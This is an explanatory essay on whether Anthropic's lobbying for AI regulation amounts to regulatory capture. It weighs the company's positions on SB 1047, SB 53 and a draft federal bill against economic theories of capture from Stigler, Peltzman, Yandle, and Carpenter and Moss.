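# Whether Anthropic's regulatory advocacy amounts to regulatory capture

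## The accusation and the policies it concerns

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2021. Since at least 2024, Anthropic has pressed American legislators to regulate companies like itself. Critics in government, venture capital and the AI industry say it wants these rules for its own benefit. They call this regulatory capture, a term for when an industry gets regulation to serve the firms being regulated instead of the public.

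Most of the disputed rules apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Each law sets its own test for who qualifies, usually combining a company's revenue or research spending with the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Much of the argument about small firms depends on where legislators set these thresholds.

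### The exchange of October 2025

On 13 October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published in his newsletter a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares people living with AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that the shapes turn out to be real creatures when the light goes on. Clark called present systems "a real and mysterious creature", described himself as "deeply afraid", and said he could see a path to AI systems that design their own successors.

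The talk contained little specific policy. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, on mental health and child safety, and on systems that do not behave as intended, so that a "transparency regime" would exist before a crisis. He did not name a bill, a licence or a regulator. But he said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a statement of strategy.

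David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI (informally the "AI czar"), was such a reader. He replied on X the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

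The dispute began before the talk. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a federal measure to stop states from regulating AI, and that White House staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. At the end of September, California's governor signed SB 53, a law that makes large AI developers publish their safety practices. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the dispute to that law, which no other major AI company had publicly supported. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone in the field. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic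 in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 21 October. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Sacks's post prompted his response. Much of *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) covers the company's work with the Trump administration, including a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. In response to the charge itself, Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that Anthropic has tens of thousands of startup customers, who are among its most important, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

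The argument about customers is weaker than it looks, because startups that buy access to Claude to build products are different from startups that train models to compete with it. Anthropic could profit from its customers and still want to eliminate its competitors. The exemption is the better answer, since anyone can check it against the text of the law.

### Who stands to gain

Sacks spoke for an administration that wanted to remove state AI laws, and he came from venture capital, which profits when startups grow. Other venture investors had opposed similar laws before him. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a large venture firm, told the sponsor of an earlier California bill that the bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. The people who speak for startups in this dispute often have a financial interest in them, though that doesn't make the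 accusation false.

Anthropic's interest is larger and easier to quantify. When the company went public in November 2026, Amodei's 1.3 per cent stake was worth about $19.8 billion and Clark's holding about $19.9 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, owned nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic, and Amazon owned close to 11 per cent. A rule that kept competitors out would enrich all four shareholders.

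Advocating for regulation also helps Anthropic recruit engineers, a benefit that doesn't depend on keeping competitors out. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Public support for regulation strengthens that reputation even when no bill passes. Evidence that Anthropic benefits from its advocacy is therefore not enough to show regulatory capture, since it could benefit without any capture taking place.

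### Three different charges

Since October 2025 people have used the phrase "regulatory capture", or something near it, for three complaints that need separate evidence.

Sacks himself complains that the rules would shut out smaller firms, and he repeated this in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) summarises his argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, removing competition from startups and open-source models (more exactly, open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify). By then Sacks was objecting to more than SB 53, because Anthropic had begun to call for government-backed testing of models before release. He compared the result to the Department of Motor Vehicles, with models queuing for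 approval while China went ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, has since said that rules made for laboratories with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. His remark appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a site that reposts other outlets' material.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage, and he pointed again to the exemptions. Kahn largely sided with him, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000, but he added that big chains probably do find the rules easier to follow. If the same is true of AI, a rule that isn't bad could still favour Anthropic somewhat, even if nobody designed it to. For the charge to succeed, the critics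 have to show that the burden reaches firms below the thresholds, or falls harder on firms just above them than on Anthropic.

Another complaint is that people close to Anthropic would do the checking. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, and he named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as a possible evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. METR had no reason to invent these social ties, so they are among the best-established facts in this dispute.

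The allegation about money has weaker support. The writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depends, through foundations, on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who put an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim and stated that it had not evaluated it. METR says it refuses funding from AI laboratories, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

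In October 2026, critics made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic writes weak rules for itself. Politico had reported that the company was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, the AEGIS draft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could step in only against a very large and imminent danger. The draft also included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law. Mowshowitz judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace (thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The same post lists grievances from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei responded by citing the company's support for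 SB 53, a delayed model release, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He said all of these had required some sacrifice from the company.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft left out some of what the company wants and that it would rework the language on preemption. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post by thezvi, includes his reply with a running commentary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than a competing House bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

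These complaints mostly do not support one another. A draft bill under which the government could hardly ever block a model is not evidence that Anthropic wants a slow federal approval queue. The complaints about exclusion and weakness can both be right, because a duty too light to trouble a trillion-dollar company may still be heavy for a small one. But they call for opposite remedies, since Sacks wants no agency at all and the critics of the draft want one with more power.

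### What Anthropic has asked for

The record of Anthropic's positions begins with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. In 2025 the company's main concern was a proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei called it "too blunt" in the *New York Times* and asked for a national transparency standard instead, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reported.

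State laws and broader federal proposals came next. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws that Anthropic helped pass. The essay came out in June 2026 with a plan for binding federal rules, the Advanced AI Framework, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes. The list ends with two essays on slowing AI development, dated 12 September (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*) and 30 November (Mynavi News, 2026, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*).

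| Date | Measure | Anthropic's position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | SB 1047, California | No support unless amended; after amendment, benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Anthropic, Anthropic |
| May and June 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Opposed | Albergotti, CNA |
| July 2025 | Anthropic's transparency proposal | Offered as a model for federal law | The Decoder |
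| September 2025 | SB 53, California | Supported | The Decoder |
| 2025 | RAISE Act, New York | Supported | Amodei |
| Early 2026 | SB 315, Illinois | Supported | Amodei |
| June 2026 | Advanced AI Framework | Proposed mandatory outside testing and a federal power to block models | The Decoder |
| 12 September 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Called for slower development until safety research catches up | Seul and colleagues |
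| October 2026 | AEGIS draft | Circulated to congressional offices, with preemption of some state laws | CNA |
| 30 November 2026 | "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" | Proposed five principles for legislation, with federal law as a minimum | Mynavi News |

Amodei's positions on preemption are more consistent than they may seem. He objected to the moratorium because it would have blocked state regulation without replacing it, and he wrote in October 2025 that a uniform federal approach was preferable to a patchwork of state laws. A federal bill that overrides some state law is consistent with those positions if the federal rules are strong. Critics of the AEGIS draft dispute whether it met that condition. Six weeks after the draft became public, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that would let states go further in many areas.

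#### The two letters on SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and containing its dangers. It would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue a developer whose protocol fell short even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic called the last of these "pre-harm enforcement" and devoted most of the July letter to arguing against it.

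The company wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division. It wanted to limit pre-harm enforcement to three situations: a developer failing to write, publish or follow a protocol; a developer making materially false statements about one; and an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. It asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, as well as the identity checks on large cloud computing customers, which it said duplicated federal requirements. It also wanted to narrow whistleblower protections by excluding contractors, remove any mention of criminal penalties, and extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days.

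Anthropic proposed liability after the fact instead. Developers would decide what went into their own protocols, and if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share responsibility. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product had revealed many ambiguities, so the company thought a state agency would quite likely prescribe the wrong things.

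Legislators partly met Anthropic's requests by dropping the division and narrowing enforcement. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. In the August letter, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits now probably exceeded its costs, though he was "not certain of this". He still disliked the mandatory audits, which he found ambiguous, and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

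These letters tend to count against Sacks's version of the charge. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have had reason to support the original bill, which was demanding and provided for an agency and lawsuits. Anthropic instead tried to make the bill lighter, and even warned that the agency might end up harming startups and independent developers. The deletion it requested that bears most directly on competition was the pricing section. A uniform-pricing rule limits a large seller's freedom to favour some customers over others, and Anthropic sells access to models and buys enormous amounts of computing power. It said the section had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. This request is one line in a seven-page letter and only weakly supports the theory that Anthropic sought to exclude competitors.

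The July 2024 letter gives more support to the view that Anthropic weakens the rules that bind it. Nearly every change in the letter reduced a large developer's obligations to the state before an accident. Anthropic gave a reason that was respectable at the time, and the liability it proposed instead was real. Still, the letter makes the 2026 AEGIS draft less surprising, because the draft has a trigger similar to the 2024 exception for "imminent, catastrophic risks".

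#### From disclosure to testing and blocking

Amodei describes the state laws that Anthropic supported in 2025 and early 2026 as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to publish their safety plans and test results and to report incidents, but they give nobody the power to stop a model. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He argued that frontier models should go through mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration, and that the government should be able to block a release that presents unacceptable risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other dangers. The framework applies these duties only to developers that exceed set thresholds for training computation and for either revenue or research spending.

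Amodei's explanation is that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not say what form the danger would take or how to test for it, so a detailed law written then would probably have targeted the wrong things. He cites the company's experience with its own voluntary policies, where a fixed list of requirements can leave out serious risks while trivial items take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. He saw disclosure as a way to gather evidence for more precise laws later. The cybersecurity abilities of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, he wrote, threatened the financial system and critical infrastructure and settled the question of whether the risks were real.

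Anthropic had more or less announced this change in advance. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, it wrote that a prescriptive framework might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once best practices were better established. The June 2026 essay came 22 months later. This counts in favour of the stated reason, because a company inventing a justification in 2026 could not have added the forecast to a 2024 letter. There are two reasons not to accept the account in full. The decisive evidence is Anthropic's description of what its own model can do. Amodei also writes that measures such as transparency laws "have felt like all that was possible", which does not fit 2024 very well, because California's legislature was ready to pass something stronger that year and Anthropic asked it not to.

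### Whether Anthropic is an incumbent

The charge of shutting out competitors applies only to an incumbent, a firm with an established market position to protect. Whether Anthropic was one depends heavily on the date.

Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024, the year of both SB 1047 letters, according to the prospectus figures in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). That is less than the $500 million below which, on Amodei's account, SB 53 exempts a company. Anthropic was then a well-funded challenger to OpenAI and Google. Its run rate, which projects the latest revenue over a full year, was about $1 billion at the beginning of 2025 and about $7 billion by October, when Sacks wrote his post. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that the run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026. Actual revenue rose with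 a lag, from $4.58 billion in 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

Investors raised their valuation of the company accordingly. Albergotti described it in May 2025 as a $60 billion company. A funding round a year later valued it at $965 billion, and the share offering of November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims, or about $1.1 trillion without them. The shares closed their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

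These numbers do not measure market share, and Anthropic still competes with Google, a far older company that is also one of its largest shareholders. But compared with a startup that wants to train a frontier model, Anthropic is now an incumbent, and it was already becoming one when it supported SB 53. Regulation did not put it in that position. The prospectus lists commitments of more than $450 billion for computing power by 2030, and an entrant would need money on roughly that scale regardless of regulation. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running the models takes so much computation.

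Anthropic asked for lighter rules when it was small and heavier ones once it was enormous, so the timing alone is not enough to infer its motive. A company that waited for evidence of danger would have moved in that order, but so would one that waited until it could afford the rules better than its competitors.

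## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

Long before AI, economists asked the same question about railways, airlines and oil companies. They could see which firms gained from a rule and wanted to know whether those firms had obtained it. Most of what people now mean by regulatory capture comes from the answer the Chicago economist George Stigler gave in 1971, and from later objections to it.

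### Stigler's market for regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Almost everyone now associates the phrase "regulatory capture" with him, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used it in the article.

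The argument starts from the one resource the state has and firms lack, the power to coerce. An industry can profit from that power in four ways. The state can pay it a subsidy or keep out new competitors. It can also hold back substitutes for the industry's product and promote goods that people buy along with it. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Finally, the state can enforce fixed prices, which firms in a crowded industry find hard to maintain by themselves.

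Industries seldom seek cash, though it looks like the best of these. Stigler's explanation was that a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while control of entry keeps the gain with existing firms. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer. He proposed as a general rule that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and that regulators will often slow the growth of new firms too.

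Voters put up with this because finding out what an oil quota costs them would take more effort than the answer is worth. A traveller choosing between a train and a plane learns what she needs to know and pays for her own choice, but a voter gets only an occasional vote on everything at once. Each refiner has a great deal at stake, so the refiners learn what the quota is worth to them, organise, and bring a political party the votes and resources it needs. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies and gets little in return, because few people choose a candidate for opposing oil quotas, farm subsidies and unneeded navy shipyards all together.

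Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were lower where railways had mostly short hauls, on which trucks competed with them, and higher where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. He acknowledged that a second test, on occupational licensing, produced weaker results.

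Stigler's theory fits the AI dispute badly in two ways. His typical industry acts together against a scattered public, whereas Anthropic's critics accuse one company of acting against much of its own industry. And the rival laboratories and venture funds that Anthropic would injure are few, rich and well organised, and Stigler expected such opponents to make a political favour harder to win. He found that states with many livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later, which he attributed to farmers being a well-defined group of customers. So the theory explains why Anthropic might want to control entry to the industry, but gives less reason to think it could.

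The theory also weakens Amodei's argument that exemptions for small companies are evidence that Anthropic isn't trying to exclude anyone. Stigler observed that regulation tends to be generous to small firms even when an industry has acquired it. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Exemptions in AI laws are therefore compatible with capture. They matter for their effect on the actual burden, which depends on the numbers in each law.

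A 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, found that Stigler's theory is weakest at explaining why regulation begins. Industries fight new rules too often to have plausibly obtained most of them. According to the retrospective, the theory's main contribution is explaining what happens after regulation begins. The AI laws in dispute are all new or still in draft, so they are at the stage where the theory is least reliable.

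### Regulators who also answer to voters

Stigler's account resembles an auction in which the highest bidder wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned this into mathematics and found that the winner cannot take everything. He assumed that a regulator, or the politician who appoints one, wants the largest possible majority, M:

M = n · f − (N − n) · h

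N is the number of voters, and n is the number who benefit from a rule. The term f is the net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator, which rises with the gain per person. The term h is the net probability that someone who pays for the rule opposes the regulator, which rises with the charge, which Peltzman called t. The charge can be an ordinary tax or a higher price.

If the regulator raises t, the beneficiaries receive more and f rises, but the payers lose more and h rises too. The regulator stops when a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. Each payer hands over t · B, where B is the wealth on which the charge falls, and B shrinks as t rises. The industry would like t set where t · B is largest. Near that level, a further increase brings the industry almost nothing but still angers the payers, so a regulator who wants votes always stops short of it. Even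 an industry that collects all the benefits of regulation therefore gets less than a perfectly run private cartel would take.

Peltzman then dropped the assumption that everyone within a group gets the same treatment. A regulator that can distinguish between people benefits from subsidising some consumers and charging some producers, so no single interest controls the result. Peltzman reported that Stigler had reached the same conclusion at the same time.

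A law written by politicians of this kind would probably burden Anthropic in some respects and help it in others. The burdens wouldn't rule out capture, because even an industry that succeeds in influencing regulation has to accept some of them, and the benefits wouldn't prove it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In a 1983 article for the magazine *Regulation*, the economist Bruce Yandle added another complication. His example was the laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also gained from them because legal shops closed for the day. The two groups didn't have to meet or like each other. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable argument for laws that also made the bootleggers money. Yandle thought a rule with both kinds of supporter was more likely to pass and survive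 than a rule with only one.

In the AI dispute, the obvious Baptists are researchers and campaigners who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who don't sell models. Anthropic would be the bootlegger if the rules do keep its competitors from selling their models. But the company also does much of the Baptists' arguing, as Clark did in Berkeley.

The same actor can be both the bootlegger and the Baptist in Yandle's story. A bootlegger who sincerely believed in temperance would still benefit when the legal shops closed on Sunday. The sincerity of Anthropic's founders, which some critics deny and most defenders insist on, therefore settles less than either side supposes, because it bears on their intent but not on what a rule does to competitors.

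Better evidence comes from policies on which Baptists and bootleggers disagree. Both want the liquor shops closed, but the Baptist also wants the sheriff to arrest bootleggers. Similarly, an AI company that cared mainly about safety would accept strict enforcement against itself, even of duties it does not yet meet, while one that cared mainly about advantage would prefer duties that it already meets and its competitors don't, with little enforcement of anything else. Safety advocates' objections to the AEGIS draft are therefore some evidence about motive.

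### A definition and a standard of proof

Both profit and conviction can motivate support for the same law, so a useful definition of capture must require more than that someone benefits. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) provides the definition scholars cite most for this purpose. It says capture occurs when regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, capture can happen in a legislature or an agency, and "elements of" an industry can bring it about, so a single company would be enough.

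They ask anyone who alleges capture to establish three things:

- a model of the public interest that is definite enough for someone to show that it is wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a firm had a motive for capture, or that it benefited from a rule, isn't enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare motive to a quarrel that neighbours heard between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would give the police reason to suspect the son but no grounds to convict him. A firm can also benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They quote the economist Roger Noll on the danger of circular reasoning, since every regulation redistributes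 income and a search for winners is almost certain to find some. They concede that such a high standard of proof will leave some real capture undiagnosed, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

Carpenter and Moss apply a strict standard of evidence, even to a famous letter about the railways. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it contains a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and no direct evidence that the prediction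 came true. Clark's remark about a crisis giving policymakers "air cover" is far vaguer than Olney's letter, so by this standard it proves less.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, quotes a looser definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, under which capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms". By that definition, Anthropic achieved capture in 2024, when California's legislators amended SB 1047 partly at its request. The definition also covers every trade union and charity that has ever got a clause changed. Capture in this sense is ordinary politics, but Sacks plainly meant the word as an accusation.

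The stricter definition is hard to apply because it requires a standard for the public interest. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested taking that standard from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An agency would then be captured if it served the industry instead of the statute's purpose. This works well for an old agency with a clear mandate, but badly for most of the AI dispute, where people disagree about what the statutes should contain. Carpenter and Moss mention two alternatives, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. Anyone who accuses Anthropic of capture therefore has to choose a standard and defend it.

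Capture also comes in degrees. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. In strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation at all, or with an entirely new law and agency. To use capture as an argument against having any AI agency, Sacks would therefore have to show the strong kind. Evidence that Anthropic had bent a rule somewhat in its favour would support fixing the rule.

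### Keeping competitors out and wearing rules down

Stigler described what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain regulation that keeps out competitors. Carpenter calls the opposite case corrosive capture, in which an industry makes regulation less strict or less costly for itself than lawmakers intended or than would serve the public interest. An agency may stop enforcing a rule or lose jurisdiction over the firms that most need oversight. Preemption can have the same effect. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and nothing equally strict replaced those laws.

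Most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosion, in which companies weaken the rules that govern them. Carpenter and Moss suggest that companies might find this easier to pursue than barriers to entry, because lighter rules benefit nearly every firm in an industry and the firms can agree on a message. A barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, and the firms it hurts will object. A company that campaigns for stricter rules while others in its industry campaign against them is therefore an unusual candidate for either kind of capture, though still a possible one.

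They add that deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can repeatedly approve or reject what legislators do. This qualification helps Anthropic, since capture would be harder to prove in a weak federal AI law passed after open debate than in an agency's quiet decision to let a company off. It applies less to a draft that a company circulates privately among congressional offices, at least until the text becomes public.

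### Lobbying, lucky firms and shared outlooks

Lobbying, policy failures without corporate involvement, and failed attempts by companies to win a bad rule can all be mistaken for regulatory capture. Lobbying is the most common of the three. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls some industry participation inevitable and even desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies have. The paper treats influence as capture only when it produces an outcome against the public interest.

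A rule can also help a firm that did nothing improper to get it. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they complied with it. He presumed that they had come to value the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the companies' silence had other possible explanations, such as inertia, the difficulty of changing any American policy, and public support for the standard. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is similarly ambiguous. The company had published its own safety policy two years before the law required large developers to publish theirs, so complying probably cost it little. That is consistent with a plan to burden less prepared competitors, but also with the simpler explanation that the company adopted a practice early because it thought it worthwhile,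 and then recommended it.

The third is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Officials absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary through repeated contact, through common friends, or because they admire the people involved, and they may not notice. Carpenter and Moss take the idea seriously but hold it to the same standard as any other kind of capture: the shared outlook has to harm the public, and companies must have set out to create it for private gain. A legislator and an Anthropic executive may instead both fear AI because they have read the same researchers. The social ties between laboratories and the bodies that evaluate them are a good reason to ask whether cultural capture has occurred, but friendship alone doesn't prove it.

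### Airlines and cigarettes

Airline regulation is the closest thing to a proven case. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between American cities. From its creation in 1938 until Stigler wrote in 1971, it allowed no new trunk airlines, the carriers on the main long-distance routes. In February 1975 Donald Baker, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, told a Senate subcommittee that regulatory agencies in general, including the board, had used their broad discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Congress later deregulated the airlines and abolished the board.

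Carpenter and Moss think this case probably comes closer to meeting their standard than any other in the United States. Critics had a model of the public interest, in which travellers benefit from competition, and they could point to decades of decisions that protected the existing airlines. But Carpenter and Moss still find it hard to prove the third element, that the airlines' deliberate efforts caused the board's policy. The board might have turned entrants away because it mistakenly believed that competition would ruin the service.

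Nothing in the record of AI regulation is as lopsided as the airlines' thirty-three years without a new entrant. If scholars hesitate to call even that capture, then capture by Anthropic would be expected to go unproven even if some had occurred, so a finding of "unproven" would not show that there was none.

The tobacco industry offers a closer parallel, because there too a leading company asked for regulation. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law, as did anti-smoking groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Its largest rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Critics called the law the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's main brand. The critics had a case because limits on advertising make it harder for a small brand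 to take customers from a famous one, and the law requires new products to get the agency's authorisation, whereas products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without it.

Yandle's bootlegger and Baptists thus supported the same bill. Whether the law is also a case of capture depends on what it is compared with. Before 2009 the agency had no such authority. If the public interest lies in fewer deaths from smoking, a law that restricts advertising and puts cigarettes under a health regulator moves policy towards that interest and so is not capture, however much Philip Morris gained. But the law also forbids the agency to ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero, and it left menthol out of a ban on other flavours. Someone who thinks Congress could have passed a stronger law without Philip Morris's support may see weak corrosive capture in those limits.

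The same choice of baseline affects the argument about Anthropic. SB 53 adds a duty to disclose compared with having no law, but it is much lighter than the original SB 1047. A critic who switches baselines without saying so can make almost any statute look captured, and a defender can use the same switch to make it look free of capture.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in few hands. All of these conditions are present in AI. Capture could also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, universities, the healthcare industry and the media, among others, any of which might want to shape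 what a central regulator does. None of this shows what kind of capture to look for, but two empirical studies help with that.

Wei and colleagues held 17 semi-structured interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff. The others were with academics, researchers and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four of these were in Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewers asked what AI regulation should achieve, what companies wanted from it, and how they tried to get it.

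Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that AI developers were not then seeking protection from competitors because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run cost a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue since then, but the rising cost of computing has strengthened the second.

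Some of the interviews still support the suspicion. A former congressional staff member suggested that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law to avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, more than any other channel, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Wei and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of companies promoting their own standards. The policy is a voluntary plan that ties Anthropic's safety measures to what its models can do. Wei and colleagues add that setting the agenda this way isn't always harmful.

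Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They also disagreed about which goals a captured policy would depart from. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their interests, and cited Andreessen Horowitz as one example. The study draws on 17 interviews from early 2024, so it is now mainly useful as a record of what informed people worried about before the current dispute began.

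Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), checked 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms by which companies influence regulation, from lobbying and political donations to hiring former officials and disregarding existing law. A group of seven experts had compiled the list of mechanisms in weekly meetings over ten months. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection the experts had shared with one another, and 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion.

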